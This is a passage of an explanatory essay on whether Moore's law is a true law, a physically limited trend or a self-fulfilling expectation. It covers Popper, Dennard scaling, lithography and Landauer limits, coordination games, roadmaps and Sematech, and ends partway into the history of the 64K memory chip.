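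But Moore predicted component counts and left the inventions to the engineers. An insurance company similarly forecasts the number of house fires next year without knowing which houses will burn. Popper's argument rules out predicting *what* people will discover, but it is much less clear that it rules out predicting how fast a well-funded search will produce results. Such a forecast has to rely on the past record of discovery, which is itself a trend. Popper also limited the argument himself. According to naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he allowed in his 1957 preface that economists can test theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

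The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, reviewing Popper's book in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (1959), complained that he often could not identify who had held the theory Popper was attacking. For technology, at least, the American historian Henry Adams is a good candidate. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction in 1904. He later extended the law to human thought, which he believed to progress as regularly as bodies move. He wrongly concluded that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

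Kurzweil is a less clear case. Fisher and Severini note that he has called the singularity our "destiny", which is the language Popper objected to. But Kurzweil also argues that the trend will continue because each technology supplies the tools for the next, which is a claim about conditions and could be true.

### Taking the conditions away

The table applies Popper's remedy to Moore's law. It lists six conditions, what would probably happen if each one failed, and the closest thing to a real test so far.

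| Condition | If it failed | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|
| Firms keep doing research | Counts level off after a few years | None |
| Engineers keep finding new techniques | Doubling slows | Gains from better layouts ran short around 1975, and the doubling time went from one year to about two |
| Customers want complex chips | Nobody makes the chips that would be on the line | The gap in Moore's chart from 1965 to 1968 |
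| Components keep getting cheaper | Doubling lasts only while buyers accept higher prices per chip | The recent rise in manufacturing cost per unit area |
| Firms compete | Doubling probably slows | None |
| Transistors can still shrink | Growth has to come from larger chips or more silicon per package | Nvidia's B200, which joins two pieces of silicon |

Moore's Law depends on continued research, whereas eclipses would arrive on time even if every astronomer stopped work. If every chip firm stopped research tomorrow, factories would go on making today's chips, and a few nearly finished designs might still reach the market. Manufacturers could also join more pieces of silicon in one package using existing methods. After that, the number of components on the best chip would stop rising, even though the laws of physics would be unchanged and existing transistors would switch as before.

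Moore's law fails the counterfactual test because the supposition is consistent with physics but would end the doubling. The supposition is extreme, but the second and third rows of the table describe milder changes that really happened. In one, the rate roughly halved, and in the other, the most complex chips disappeared from the chart for several years.

The row on competition is the least certain. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* attributes the doubling to chaotic competition among dozens of companies. A monopolist would feel less pressure to improve its chips quickly, but it would still have some reason to improve them, because it would have to persuade customers to replace chips that worked.

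Only the last condition is physical. Governments could pay for research if firms gave up, and new uses could revive demand, but no one can change the size of an atom. Physics can therefore end the doubling even if the other conditions hold, but it can't sustain the doubling without them. Dennard scaling, the 1974 rules by which a smaller transistor also runs faster at constant power per area, follows from physics and has the same limitation. The rules give the effect of shrinking a transistor by a certain amount, but not the year in which anyone will do it.

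Some of the conditions that Moore's law depends on are also trends, a possibility Popper noted, and this makes the forecast more fragile. If factories get more expensive with each generation of chips, for instance, the market has to keep growing to pay for them. A person extrapolating Moore's law is then also extrapolating the growth of the market, usually without having looked at it.

### Laws that hold other things being equal

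None of this makes Moore's law unreliable. Economists and biologists work almost entirely with generalizations that have exceptions, which philosophers call *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) gives several examples. A lack of vitamin C causes scurvy. When demand for a good rises and supply stays fixed, its price rises. The number of species S on an island grows with the island's area A according to S = c × A^z, where c and z depend on the kind of species and the group of islands. If z is 0.25, an island has to be sixteen times as large to hold twice as many species.

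All of these laws can fail. A government may fix the price of gasoline, and a farmer may fill a small island with chickens. Scientists still use them to predict, explain and intervene, and they support counterfactuals within limits. On Lange's view, they differ from the laws of physics in degree. A law of physics would hold under any supposition consistent with the laws, while the species-area law has to hold only under those that matter to people who study islands.

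Physics also has cases between a law and a trend, such as Galileo's law of falling bodies. Bodies near the Earth's surface accelerate at about 9.8 meters per second squared, but this figure depends on the Earth's mass and radius. If the Earth had twice the mass and the same radius, the figure would be 19.6. Galileo's law still predicts very well because the Earth's mass is nearly constant.

In an even closer comparison from *Laws, Scientific*, the position of a car's gas pedal determines the car's top speed. This relation supports counterfactuals about how fast the car would have gone with the pedal half an inch from the floor, but not with a different engine. Moore's law also holds under some changes and not others. If Intel had gone bankrupt in 1985, other firms would probably have kept component counts on much the same path, but they could not have done so if the whole industry had stopped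 research.

Past cases of a regularity can be evidence for the next one even if the regularity isn't a law. In an example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, a room contains a hundred men, and the first fifty asked are all third sons. It would be silly to call this a law, but it is reasonable to become more confident that the next man is a third son too, because something presumably explains who got into the room. The fifty answers are much weaker evidence about men outside the room. Similarly, decades of doubling are good evidence about the next few years, when conditions will be mostly the same, and weaker evidence about 2045.

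There is a respectable case for calling Moore's law a law of this weaker kind. Moore gave a mechanism, since cleaner manufacturing raises the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each one. The doubling continued as the products changed from memory chips to processors to GPUs, and through the price collapse of the mid-1980s. The strongest evidence is the 1975 version's success as a prediction, which few economic forecasts have matched. Moore's example for that year had about 32,000 components. Doubling every two years from there gives about 760 billion in 2024, when the B200 had 208 billion. The projection was too high by less than two doublings after 49 years, although Moore was forecasting only the next decade.

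The form of Moore's law is a problem for this case, though. Most *ceteris paribus* laws connect a cause with an effect, such as demand with price. This connection is central to the account of the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, in which a useful generalization describes what would happen if someone changed one variable and left unrelated ones alone. Moore's law connects component counts with the date, which doesn't cause anything. To make it a proper *ceteris paribus* law, one would have to replace the date with whatever causes the counts to rise, such as research spending or cumulative production. Wright's law, by which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, already has a more suitable form.

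### The revised doubling time

A law with exceptions can easily become impossible to refute. Lange gives the example of a runner who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile. After each failure the runner adds a condition, such as not on this track or not on sunny Tuesdays in March, and soon isn't claiming anything. Philosophers recognize this as a dilemma, because most laws with exceptions are false without the words "other things being equal", but adding those words may make them trivially true.

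Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey propose that anyone who uses the hedge is committed to explaining every exception by something that others can confirm independently. Moore's law meets this standard fairly well, since a historian could, for example, check the reasons given for the gap of 1965 to 1968. But the standard is too easy to meet. John Earman and John Roberts point out that it would also admit "other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity", because a sphere's molecular structure can always explain why it does not conduct.

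The 1975 revision is a harder case for Moore's defenders. Friedman and Hanbicki (2021), in *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics*, call Moore's law a "regularity" that people observed in hindsight and extended on the assumption that its conditions would last. They add that it can always "warp itself" to fit the evidence, which would make it untestable. Yet they also state it as a hypothesis, that transistor counts will keep doubling about every two years and are a good measure of performance, and argue that this is false. Both criticisms can be right only if they apply to different versions of the law. The version with a fixed two-year interval can be tested, but a version that lets anyone change the interval or the type of chip cannot.

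Moore's revision was better than the runner's excuses, because he gave a reason for it in advance and his new rate could have turned out wrong. But it still shows that he was describing a trend. Physicists revised the half-life of carbon-14 from 5,568 years to about 5,730 because they had measured it better, and the atoms had been decaying at the same rate all along. Moore changed his number because he expected the rate itself to change. If the number of components on a chip had kept doubling every year from 1975, a chip in 2024 would have had nearly 90 million times as many as the B200 has.

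A second revision would be harder to defend if it came only after chips had fallen behind. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, proposes a version in which growth stays high but gradually slows, and cautiously bets that it will last another 20 years. Such a law is testable if its author fixes the rate of slowing in advance. If people may lower the predicted growth rate whenever chips miss the target, the law predicts only that component counts will rise, and we can infer very little about 2045 from that.

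## What physics settles about chip scaling

If people can revise Moore's law whenever chips fall behind, we can't use it to predict when the doubling will end. Physics does set fairly clear limits on how small and how cool a transistor can get, but it doesn't determine how quickly chips approach those limits. The doubling time went from about one year to about two in the mid-1970s, even though the properties of silicon hadn't changed.

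MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026) recounts a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman argued that no physical law prevents anyone from writing the whole *Encyclopædia Britannica* on the head of a pin. He said people just had not built the tools yet. Physical law did not determine when they would build them.

### Dennard's rules

In the type of transistor that most modern chips use, current flows from a "source" to a "drain" through a short channel of silicon. The gate sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer. A voltage on the gate draws charge into the channel and turns the transistor on. The voltage at which this happens is called the threshold.

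Shortening only the channel stops a transistor from switching properly, because the drain starts to interfere with the gate's control. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, avoided this by dividing the voltages and every length, including the thickness of the insulator, by a factor k. They also multiplied the concentration of added atoms in the silicon by k. An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance, so the field inside the small transistor is the same as in the large one, and charges move at the same speed.

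The rest follows in a few steps. Each transistor takes up 1/k² of the area, so k² times as many fit. Charges cross a channel 1/k as long at an unchanged speed, so the delay falls by k and the clock can run k times faster. The energy of one switching event is proportional to C × V², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge stored per volt. Capacitance falls by k and V² by k², so the energy falls by k³. Power per unit area is the number of transistors times the energy per switch times the switches per second:

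k² × (1/k³) × k = 1.

| Quantity | Multiplied by | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | k² | 1.96 |
| Delay | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Energy per switch | 1/k³ | 0.36 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 |

The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical scaling factor for one generation of chips. Each generation could therefore hold about twice as many transistors, running 40 percent faster, without getting hotter.

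Dennard's team at IBM tested the rules with k = 5, shrinking the channel from about 5 micrometers to 1 micrometer. The current curves of the two transistors matched once the team rescaled them by five. The team attributed the exactness of the match to luck, since they were unsure of the channel lengths. Better measurements showed charges moving about 10 percent less easily in the small device, which is still a very good result for a fivefold shrink.

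Shrinking a transistor's length and width fivefold multiplies density by 25, or about 4.6 doublings. That takes under five years at Moore's 1965 rate of one doubling a year, and over nine at his 1975 rate of one every two years. Dennard's scaling rules are consistent with both rates.

Manufacturers did not always follow the rules even when they could. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, they kept chips at 5 volts to suit the systems around them, while features shrank from 2 micrometers to 0.5. If clock speed rises fourfold with that shrinkage, the formula gives a 16-fold rise in power per unit area. Voltages later came down, but the National Research Council notes that power densities kept rising.

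### Why the rules stopped working

Dennard and colleagues had already recognized in 1974 that a transistor still conducts some current below its threshold voltage, which limits scaling. This current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, and at room temperature even an ideal transistor needs a drop of about 60 millivolts for each tenfold reduction. That figure depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor doesn't lower it.

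This hardly mattered at first, because a typical threshold in 1974 was about 2 volts, which on paper allows 33 tenfold reductions in current between "on" and "off". A threshold of 0.6 volts allows ten. Two more generations of scaling at k = 1.4 would halve the threshold to 0.3 volts and allow only five, so each switched-off transistor would leak about 100,000 times as much current as at 0.6 volts.

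The insulator under the gate was also approaching the thickness of a single atom. Markov's 2014 review, *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, puts its thickness at half a nanometer in the "22 nm" generation. Current leaks through a layer that thin, and a few missing atoms can change how the transistor behaves.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) report in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that leakage grew from about 0.01 percent of switching power when features were 1 micrometer wide to roughly 10 percent at 100 nanometers. In the early 2000s the industry's roadmap projected that leakage would dominate by the end of the decade. It did not, because engineers stopped lowering the voltage much and, in the 2010s, adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and which leaks far less. One study from 2014 put leakage below 2 percent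 of a processor's energy.

If the voltage stays constant, the k² saving from lowering it is lost, and each generation multiplies power per unit area by k at an unchanged clock frequency, or by k² if the clock speeds up as before. With k = 1.4 and the faster clock, the same area produces about twice the heat every generation. Intel canceled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. The roadmap had once predicted 10 gigahertz for the "45 nm" generation, but manufacturers delivered 3 to 4 gigahertz.

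Transistor counts still kept rising. Designers divided the work among several slower processor cores on one chip and left parts of the chip switched off at any given time. The Computer History Museum's *1974* lists 234 million transistors for the Cell processor in Sony's PlayStation 3, from 2006. Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022, which is a doubling every 23 months, though the H100 is a much larger chip.

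A chip with ever more transistors needs some way to limit heat, but it need not be Dennard scaling, and after the mid-2000s it mostly wasn't. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) therefore overstates things a little when it argues that such a chip would eventually melt unless each generation followed Dennard's rules. Physics ended the steady rise in clock frequency, which many people had taken to be part of Moore's law, but the law's claim about component counts survived. Rambus, a chip technology company, quotes Intel's Mark Bohr conceding that the 1974 rules are no longer enough and arguing that new materials and transistor shapes would take over.

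### The finest line a lens can print

Chipmakers still have to print the transistors. The narrowest line in a regular pattern of lines and gaps is

k₁ × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The process factor k₁ (no relation to Dennard's k) depends on the lighting, the mask and the light-sensitive film. The textbook value is 0.5. For a single exposure it can't go below 0.25, because past that point the optics no longer catch the two beams of light needed to form the pattern.

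| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | Line at k₁ = 0.5 | Line at k₁ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet, with water under the lens | 193 nm | 1.35 | 71 nm | 36 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 20 nm | 10 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet, high aperture | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 12 nm | 6 nm |

According to the textbook resolution limit, manufacturers should not be able to print 65-nanometer features with 193-nanometer light. By 2014 they had used it for chips as advanced as the "14 nm" generation, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC still made its first "7 nm" chips with it in 2018. Manufacturers lit the mask from an angle and distorted its shapes to compensate for blurring, sometimes so much that the mask hardly resembled the circuit. To get below 36 nanometers, they also printed one layer in several exposures, each filling gaps left by the last. The limit on a single exposure held,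 despite Markov's remark that some limits are clearly "formulated to be broken", and engineers got past it by paying for more exposures.

Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength 14 times shorter, but lines become only 3.5 times narrower because the first machines had a much smaller aperture. These machines have to use mirrors, since glass absorbs the light. Density increases about twelvefold, or 3.6 doublings. The formula doesn't predict when such machines would work. In 2014, Markov wrote that their light sources still lacked sufficient energy but were improving.

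### The size of atoms

The pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats about every half nanometer. According to Markov, atomic spacing limits even radical designs to one device per nanometer.

Ho and colleagues divide the H100's area of 814 square millimeters by its 80 billion transistors to get about 10,000 square nanometers per transistor, or a square 100 nanometers on a side. A chip with one transistor per square nanometer would therefore be 10,000 times denser. That is 13.3 doublings, so at one doubling every two years from 2022, a flat chip would reach that density before 2050.

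Real transistors need more space than that. Ho and colleagues put the smallest plausible width at between 2.5 and 15 nanometers. If each transistor occupies a square of that width, with no room for wiring, 5.5 to 10.7 doublings remain, enough to last until between 2033 and 2043 at the same pace. Physics thus gives the latest dates to which flat chips could keep up this pace, though it could slow long before then.

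### The energy to erase a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum amount of heat for erasing one bit. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterward it has one known value. The lost uncertainty has to reappear in the surroundings as entropy, which at temperature T means heat of at least

k_B × T × ln 2,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

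According to Physics World, the energy per switch has fallen a millionfold, from nanojoules in older separate transistors to femtojoules in modern chips. A femtojoule is still about 350,000 times Landauer's minimum. Volkan Gurses's "How far can we push computing?" (MIT Technology Review, October 2026) similarly puts today's chips at less than a million times the minimum, according to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026).

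Ordinary chips can't use most of that gap. Random thermal motion would flip a bit protected by only the minimum energy about half the time, and Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes ten to a hundred times more. Wires are a bigger problem. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules, and fetching one from external memory takes several thousand. Counting the energy used by both switching and wiring, they estimate that chips of the present kind can become about 200 times more energy-efficient than the H100, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five either way.

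The estimate assumes that chips keep throwing away the energy stored in each switch. A reversible computer would not have to, because its inputs can always be reconstructed from its outputs, so it never erases information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that no fundamental minimum energy is known for such machines. Nobody has made them practical at scale. Markov doubts that conventional chips would gain much from reversibility, since they lose 30 to 60 percent of their energy in wires and the amplifiers along them.

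Cooling a chip saves less energy than it seems to, because refrigeration also takes energy. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that uses about five times Landauer's minimum energy to flip at −269 °C. At that temperature, about 4 kelvin, the minimum is 75 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to 300. Including that work, the bit uses about five times the *room-temperature* minimum, and real refrigerators need much more work. If the refrigeration were anywhere near perfect, the bit would still use far less energy than those in today's chips.

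### From a limit to a date

If something improves exponentially, the time until it reaches a limit is

doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ present value).

The date depends on the logarithm of the limit, so errors in the limit change the date little. An error of a factor of ten moves it by log₂ 10, or 3.3 doublings, which is under seven years at the two-year rate. Ho and colleagues give Landauer's minimum as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, apparently leaving out the factor ln 2, but this moves the date by only half a doubling.

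*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* projected that energy efficiency, then doubling every 1.57 years, would reach Landauer's limit in 15 to 60 years. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 750-fold in 15 years and about 300 billion-fold in 60. Because the growth is exponential, an uncertainty of more than eight orders of magnitude in the remaining improvement means only a fourfold uncertainty in the time needed to reach the limit.

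An error in the doubling time is more serious. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterward. Their 200-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings, which, starting from 2023, would reach the limit around 2035 at the faster rate and around 2044 at the slower one. At five years per doubling, the date would be about 2061. We can use physics to estimate roughly how many doublings are left, but the date also depends on how long each one takes, which depends on what engineers discover and what companies fund.

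The choice of limit also matters when the possible limits are far enough apart. Markov cites two calculations, based on basic constants such as the speed of light, in which Moore's law continues for another 150 and 600 years. The industry's roadmap at the time gave it 10 to 20. *Media Monitor* reports that Gurses's article finds a gap of about 35 orders of magnitude between today's computing speed and the theoretical maximum, and calls it the least bridgeable of the gaps it considers. Kurzweil's claim that physical limits are remote is true of limits like these, but flat silicon chips will reach much closer ones first.

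### Node names and real dimensions in 2026

Chipmakers name each process node, or manufacturing generation, with a length that no longer matches anything on the chip. The table shows projections made in 2021 for the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, the current industry roadmap. Gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next, and metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next where the wires are packed most tightly.

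| Name | Year | Gate pitch | Metal pitch | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 nm" | 2022 | 48 nm | 24 nm | 1,152 nm² |
| "2 nm" | 2025 | 45 nm | 20 nm | 900 nm² |
| "1 nm" | 2027 | 42 nm | 16 nm | 672 nm² |

If the names were real lengths, going from "3 nm" to "1 nm" would make chips nine times denser. The change in pitches alone makes them 1.7 times denser in five years, a doubling time of more than six years. The printing formula helps explain why shrinking the pitches is hard. A metal pitch of 20 nanometers means lines 10 nanometers wide, which is right at the limit for one exposure on a first-generation extreme-ultraviolet machine. Lines 8 nanometers wide need either high-aperture machines or extra exposures.

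Ho and colleagues report that the roadmap's 2022 edition projected that the gate pitch would fall only to 38 nanometers by 2037. That is a 1.26-fold reduction in fifteen years, less than one generation of shrinking under Dennard's rules. The roadmap might be too pessimistic, but the industry wrote it, and its projection stops far short of the atomic limit.

Density also depends on the size of a chip's standard cells, the small building blocks that each perform one logic operation. At the same pitch, a cell that needs fewer wires across it takes up less area. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Imec, a Belgian research center that works with the leading chipmakers, now puts more weight on cell size. The roadmap's final node is named "0.3 nm", which is smaller than the repeating unit of a silicon crystal, so it can't be the length of any working part.

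Imec expects stacked transistors to become viable at "0.7 nm". Chip logic uses transistors in pairs of opposite types, which today sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, stacks one on top of the other, saving up to half the area. IBM unveiled a stacked prototype in June 2026, and Live Science's *How small can a transistor get?* links to IBM's report of 100 billion transistors in a fingernail-sized space. If that space is a square centimeter or a little more, each transistor takes up roughly a tenth of the average area per transistor on the H100. The prototype proves that this density is possible, but not that such chips can be sold at a profit.

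Stacking layers of transistors gets around the limit on flat chips, but each doubling of the transistor count requires twice as many layers, so ten years of doubling every two years would take 32 layers. Heat also has to leave through the surface, so two layers produce twice the heat per unit area unless each transistor uses half the power, and Dennard's rules no longer provide that saving. Memory makers already stack far more than 32 layers, but only a small part of a memory chip is active at once, which limits the heat.

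Stacking also speeds up computation less than one might hope. Markov applies a 1988 result about parallel machines whose parts communicate at a finite speed. A computation that takes t steps on a flat machine of unlimited size takes about t^(3/4) steps on one that can also grow upward, so 10,000 steps become 1,000. Even that speedup requires an unlimited number of layers, and Markov thinks two or three layers help mainly in other ways, such as by improving yields and making connections faster.

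MIT Technology Review writes that the "easy descent has now stalled". Suman Datta, an electrical engineer at Georgia Tech, calls the idea that density scaling has stopped "a false narrative" and says that only a few places still have the skill to continue it. The two statements are compatible, since density can keep rising after the easy part is over, though the pitches suggest that it will rise more slowly. Koomey, whose data show the slowdown in processors, also sees room for smaller switches and better software, but expects that using that room will take changes in organization and business models as well as technology.

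## Moore's law as a self-fulfilling expectation

Physics gives a rough idea of how many doublings are left, but not of how long each one will take. Many people in the chip industry think the forecast itself set the pace, because firms expected transistor counts to double on schedule and invested accordingly. People usually call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the phrase covers several mechanisms, and some would keep working much better than others if people stopped believing in Moore's law.

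### A bank run and the left side of the road

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy." In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he imagined a sound bank in 1932 that is ruined when a rumor of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their savings. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does not change its orbit. Merton required the belief to be false at first, and he noted that the bank would have survived for years without the rumor. He added that the prophet will afterward cite the outcome as proof of having been right from the start.

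It is hard to say whether Moore's forecast was false in 1965, because the chips of 1975 did not exist yet. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, avoids this problem with a counterfactual test of whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. The belief can then be arbitrary rather than false. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the situation. Depositors in a bank run think they are escaping from a failing bank, when in fact they are making it fail. British drivers know that they keep left only because everyone else does, and they have no trouble switching sides in France. Biggs therefore treats driving on the left as a self-enforcing convention, not a self-fulfilling prophecy.

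Moore's law fits this second requirement badly, since the people who supposedly misunderstand it have explained in interviews how it works. Biggs does allow for a middle case, in which Marxists may know that the revolution needs them and still draw strength from believing that history is on their side. Chip engineers could be similar. They know the next doubling takes work, but the long record of doublings makes them confident that the work will succeed.

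People often use "self-fulfilling expectation" for two other mechanisms as well. A company may set the doubling as a target for its engineers, or firms may race because each is afraid of being late.

| Mechanism | Why a firm keeps up the pace | If nobody believed the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | It takes the doubling for a fact about technology | The doubling would slow or stop |
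| Coordination point | It expects its suppliers and customers to be ready on the same date | Firms would mistime their investments until they found another schedule |
| Company target | Its managers demand it | That company might slow down |
| Race | Rivals will take its sales if it is late | Little would change |

### Three firms and a schedule

Suppose a new generation of chips needs a better printing machine from a toolmaker, a better light-sensitive film from a materials supplier, and a new production line from a chipmaker. Each firm must decide whether to spend 4 units of money before it knows what the others have done. If all three invest, the chip works and each firm takes in 10, for a profit of 6. If any firm holds back, there is no chip, and each firm that invested loses its 4.

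| What the other two firms do | Profit from investing | Profit from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Both invest | 6 | 0 |
| Only one invests | −4 | 0 |
| Neither invests | −4 | 0 |

This game has two stable outcomes, or equilibria. If all three firms invest, none gains by backing out, because it would get nothing instead of 6. If all three wait, none gains by investing alone. The technology, costs and customers are the same in both cases, and the only difference is what the firms expect of one another.

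If a firm thinks that each of the other two will independently invest with probability p, then the probability that both will invest is p². Investing is profitable on average if 10p² is more than 4, so p must be above 63 percent. If the chip depended on ten other firms instead of two, p would have to be above 91 percent. Real chips depend on many suppliers, so doubts that would hardly matter between two partners could delay a whole generation of chips.

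A public schedule helps firms coordinate because each firm can read it and knows that the others have read it too. Once a firm expects the others to follow the schedule, following it is in the firm's own interest, so nobody has to enforce it. The schedule can also settle the date. If the toolmaker is ready in two years and the chipmaker in three, an expensive machine stands idle for a year, so each would rather match the other than be early. A two-year schedule and a three-year schedule may both be stable, and the firms will probably choose the published one.

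But if the chip brings each firm only 3 instead of 10, each loses 1 even if all of them invest, so waiting is the only stable outcome, whatever schedule anyone publishes. The same is true if the chip can't be made to work. A schedule can only help firms settle on one of the outcomes that physics and customers already allow.

A race has a different structure. Suppose two memory makers earn 5 each if both take their time and 2 each if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 8 and the other earns nothing. Each firm earns more by rushing whether its rival goes slowly (8 instead of 5) or rushes (2 instead of nothing), so both rush and each earns 2 instead of 5. Neither firm needs a forecast to decide to rush, though it may need one to judge how fast is fast enough.

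### What people in the industry believed

Carver Mead, who is usually credited with naming Moore's law, also did much to make people believe it. Van Gerven (2023), in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, describes him as something of an evangelist who took Moore's latest plots on visits to universities, electronics companies and the military. Mead made the plots more credible by showing that transistors get better as they shrink. Moore warmed to the name only once the law had become "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress."

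In 1996 Moore wrote that everyone in the industry recognized that firms that did not stay on the curve "will fall behind" (quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organization RAND). Laws quotes a similar remark from Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, who in 2002 called the law "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into". Barrett said the company did not accept growing complexity as an excuse for letting the law lapse.

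These remarks support different rows of the table. Moore was describing a race, and Barrett a company target. Mead's view, that people will not make the effort unless they expect it to succeed, is the closest to Merton's idea. The lithography engineer Chris Mack combines several of these ideas in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. He argues that nothing about the trend was inevitable, and that engineers and companies kept it going because they saw its benefits and feared falling behind. All four men knew the industry well, so their testimony deserves some weight. But executives like to credit determination, and none of the four could observe how the industry would have developed without the expectation.

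The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued more generally in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that technological trends persist partly because engineers and managers expect them to and invest accordingly. He complained that economists and sociologists treated Moore's law as "a natural trajectory" and studied its effects but not its causes. The complaint was fair, but he was mainly calling for research and did not measure how much the expectation mattered.

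The clearest case of an expectation helping to fulfill itself is older than Moore's law. In the early 1960s Robert Noyce, then at Fairchild, promised to sell chips for far less than they cost to make at the time, because he expected the cost to fall. Tuomi writes that this became accepted practice in the industry after Noyce and Moore founded Intel. A low price attracts customers, and the extra production helps the factory bring down its costs.

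Suppose that unit cost falls by 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles (an invented figure), and that a manufacturer sells a chip for $5 when it costs $10 to make. The cost falls to $5 after 3.1 doublings, when the manufacturer's total output is almost nine times what it was at the start. If the low price brings in enough buyers, the forecast comes true because the manufacturer acted on it. A cautious manufacturer that charged $11 would have sold fewer chips, and its costs would have stayed high for longer. Noyce's pricing therefore seems to pass Biggs's counterfactual test, although it also depended on demand that Fairchild's confidence could not guarantee.

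### Roadmaps and Sematech

By the 1990s the industry had put its expectations in writing. Sarma and colleagues cite the 1994 roadmap of the US Semiconductor Industry Association, which used Moore's law as its baseline so that firms, investors and governments could plan research together. An international roadmap followed, backed by industry associations in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China, and covered up to about 15 years ahead. Its organizers stopped updating it in the mid-2010s, and the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems replaced it. One of the new roadmap's stated purposes is to let universities, manufacturers, equipment suppliers and national laboratories coordinate their efforts, much as the players do in the game described above.

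The international roadmap carried a disclaimer that it was for technology assessment only, "without regard to any commercial considerations", so the firms that helped write it were not promising to build anything. The roadmap could still coordinate them, because a schedule of this kind works through what firms expect of one another.

American firms had already gone beyond planning and were working together on manufacturing. *Government as Network Catalyst* (Whetsell, Siciliano and colleagues, 2019) traces Sematech, a nonprofit research consortium, to the mid-1980s, when US firms lost their majority of the world chip market to Japanese competition. Sematech began in 1987 with matching funds from the Defense Department and fourteen members that together had about 80 percent of US chip manufacturing capacity. The members sent staff to a shared factory in Austin, Texas, to improve manufacturing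 quality and keep shrinking components in line with Moore's law. The department let the members run the consortium, which admitted no foreign firms until 1996, when federal funding ended.

Sematech is weaker evidence for the power of belief than it may seem, because its members changed the costs as well as the expectations. If a subsidy covers half of each firm's 4-unit cost, investing is worthwhile when 10p² is more than 2, and the confidence a firm needs drops from 63 percent to 45. Whetsell and colleagues cite earlier research that the consortium was an important part of the policy that improved US firms' performance. Shared research and public money could explain that improvement without any effect from belief in Moore's law.

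The pace of doubling hardly changed after the industry began to publish roadmaps, judging by a crude comparison of transistor counts. The count doubled every 26 months from Intel's 4004 of 1971 to its Pentium of 1995. It doubled every 23 months from that Pentium to Nvidia's B200 of 2024, or every 24 counting only one of the B200's two pieces of silicon. The work may have been getting harder, and the pace might have dropped without the roadmaps, but the counts can't confirm this.

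The industry does not seem to have simply carried out its roadmaps. The 1994 edition scheduled the 180-nanometer generation for 2001, and the 1997 edition moved it up to 1999. This change makes more sense if firms were racing to beat the published date than if they only wanted to arrive together, which would have given them no reason to hurry. The 2001 edition gave two doubling times, 18 months and three years, but from Intel's Pentium 4 of 2000 to Nvidia's B200, transistor counts doubled about every 23 months. If the roadmap had been strictly self-fulfilling, one of its two figures should have come true.

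### The 64K memory chip

The race is easiest to see in the memory business around 1980. American companies had introduced the 16K memory chip, which holds 16,384 bits, in 1976. A year later, Japanese firms began making the chip from American designs. Between 1976 and 1979, the Japanese government organized five electronics companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Mitsubishi) into research partnerships and paid 40 percent of the cost. These firms were behind the Americans in technology, and memory was a good place to catch up because the chips were standardized, fairly simple to design and in great demand.

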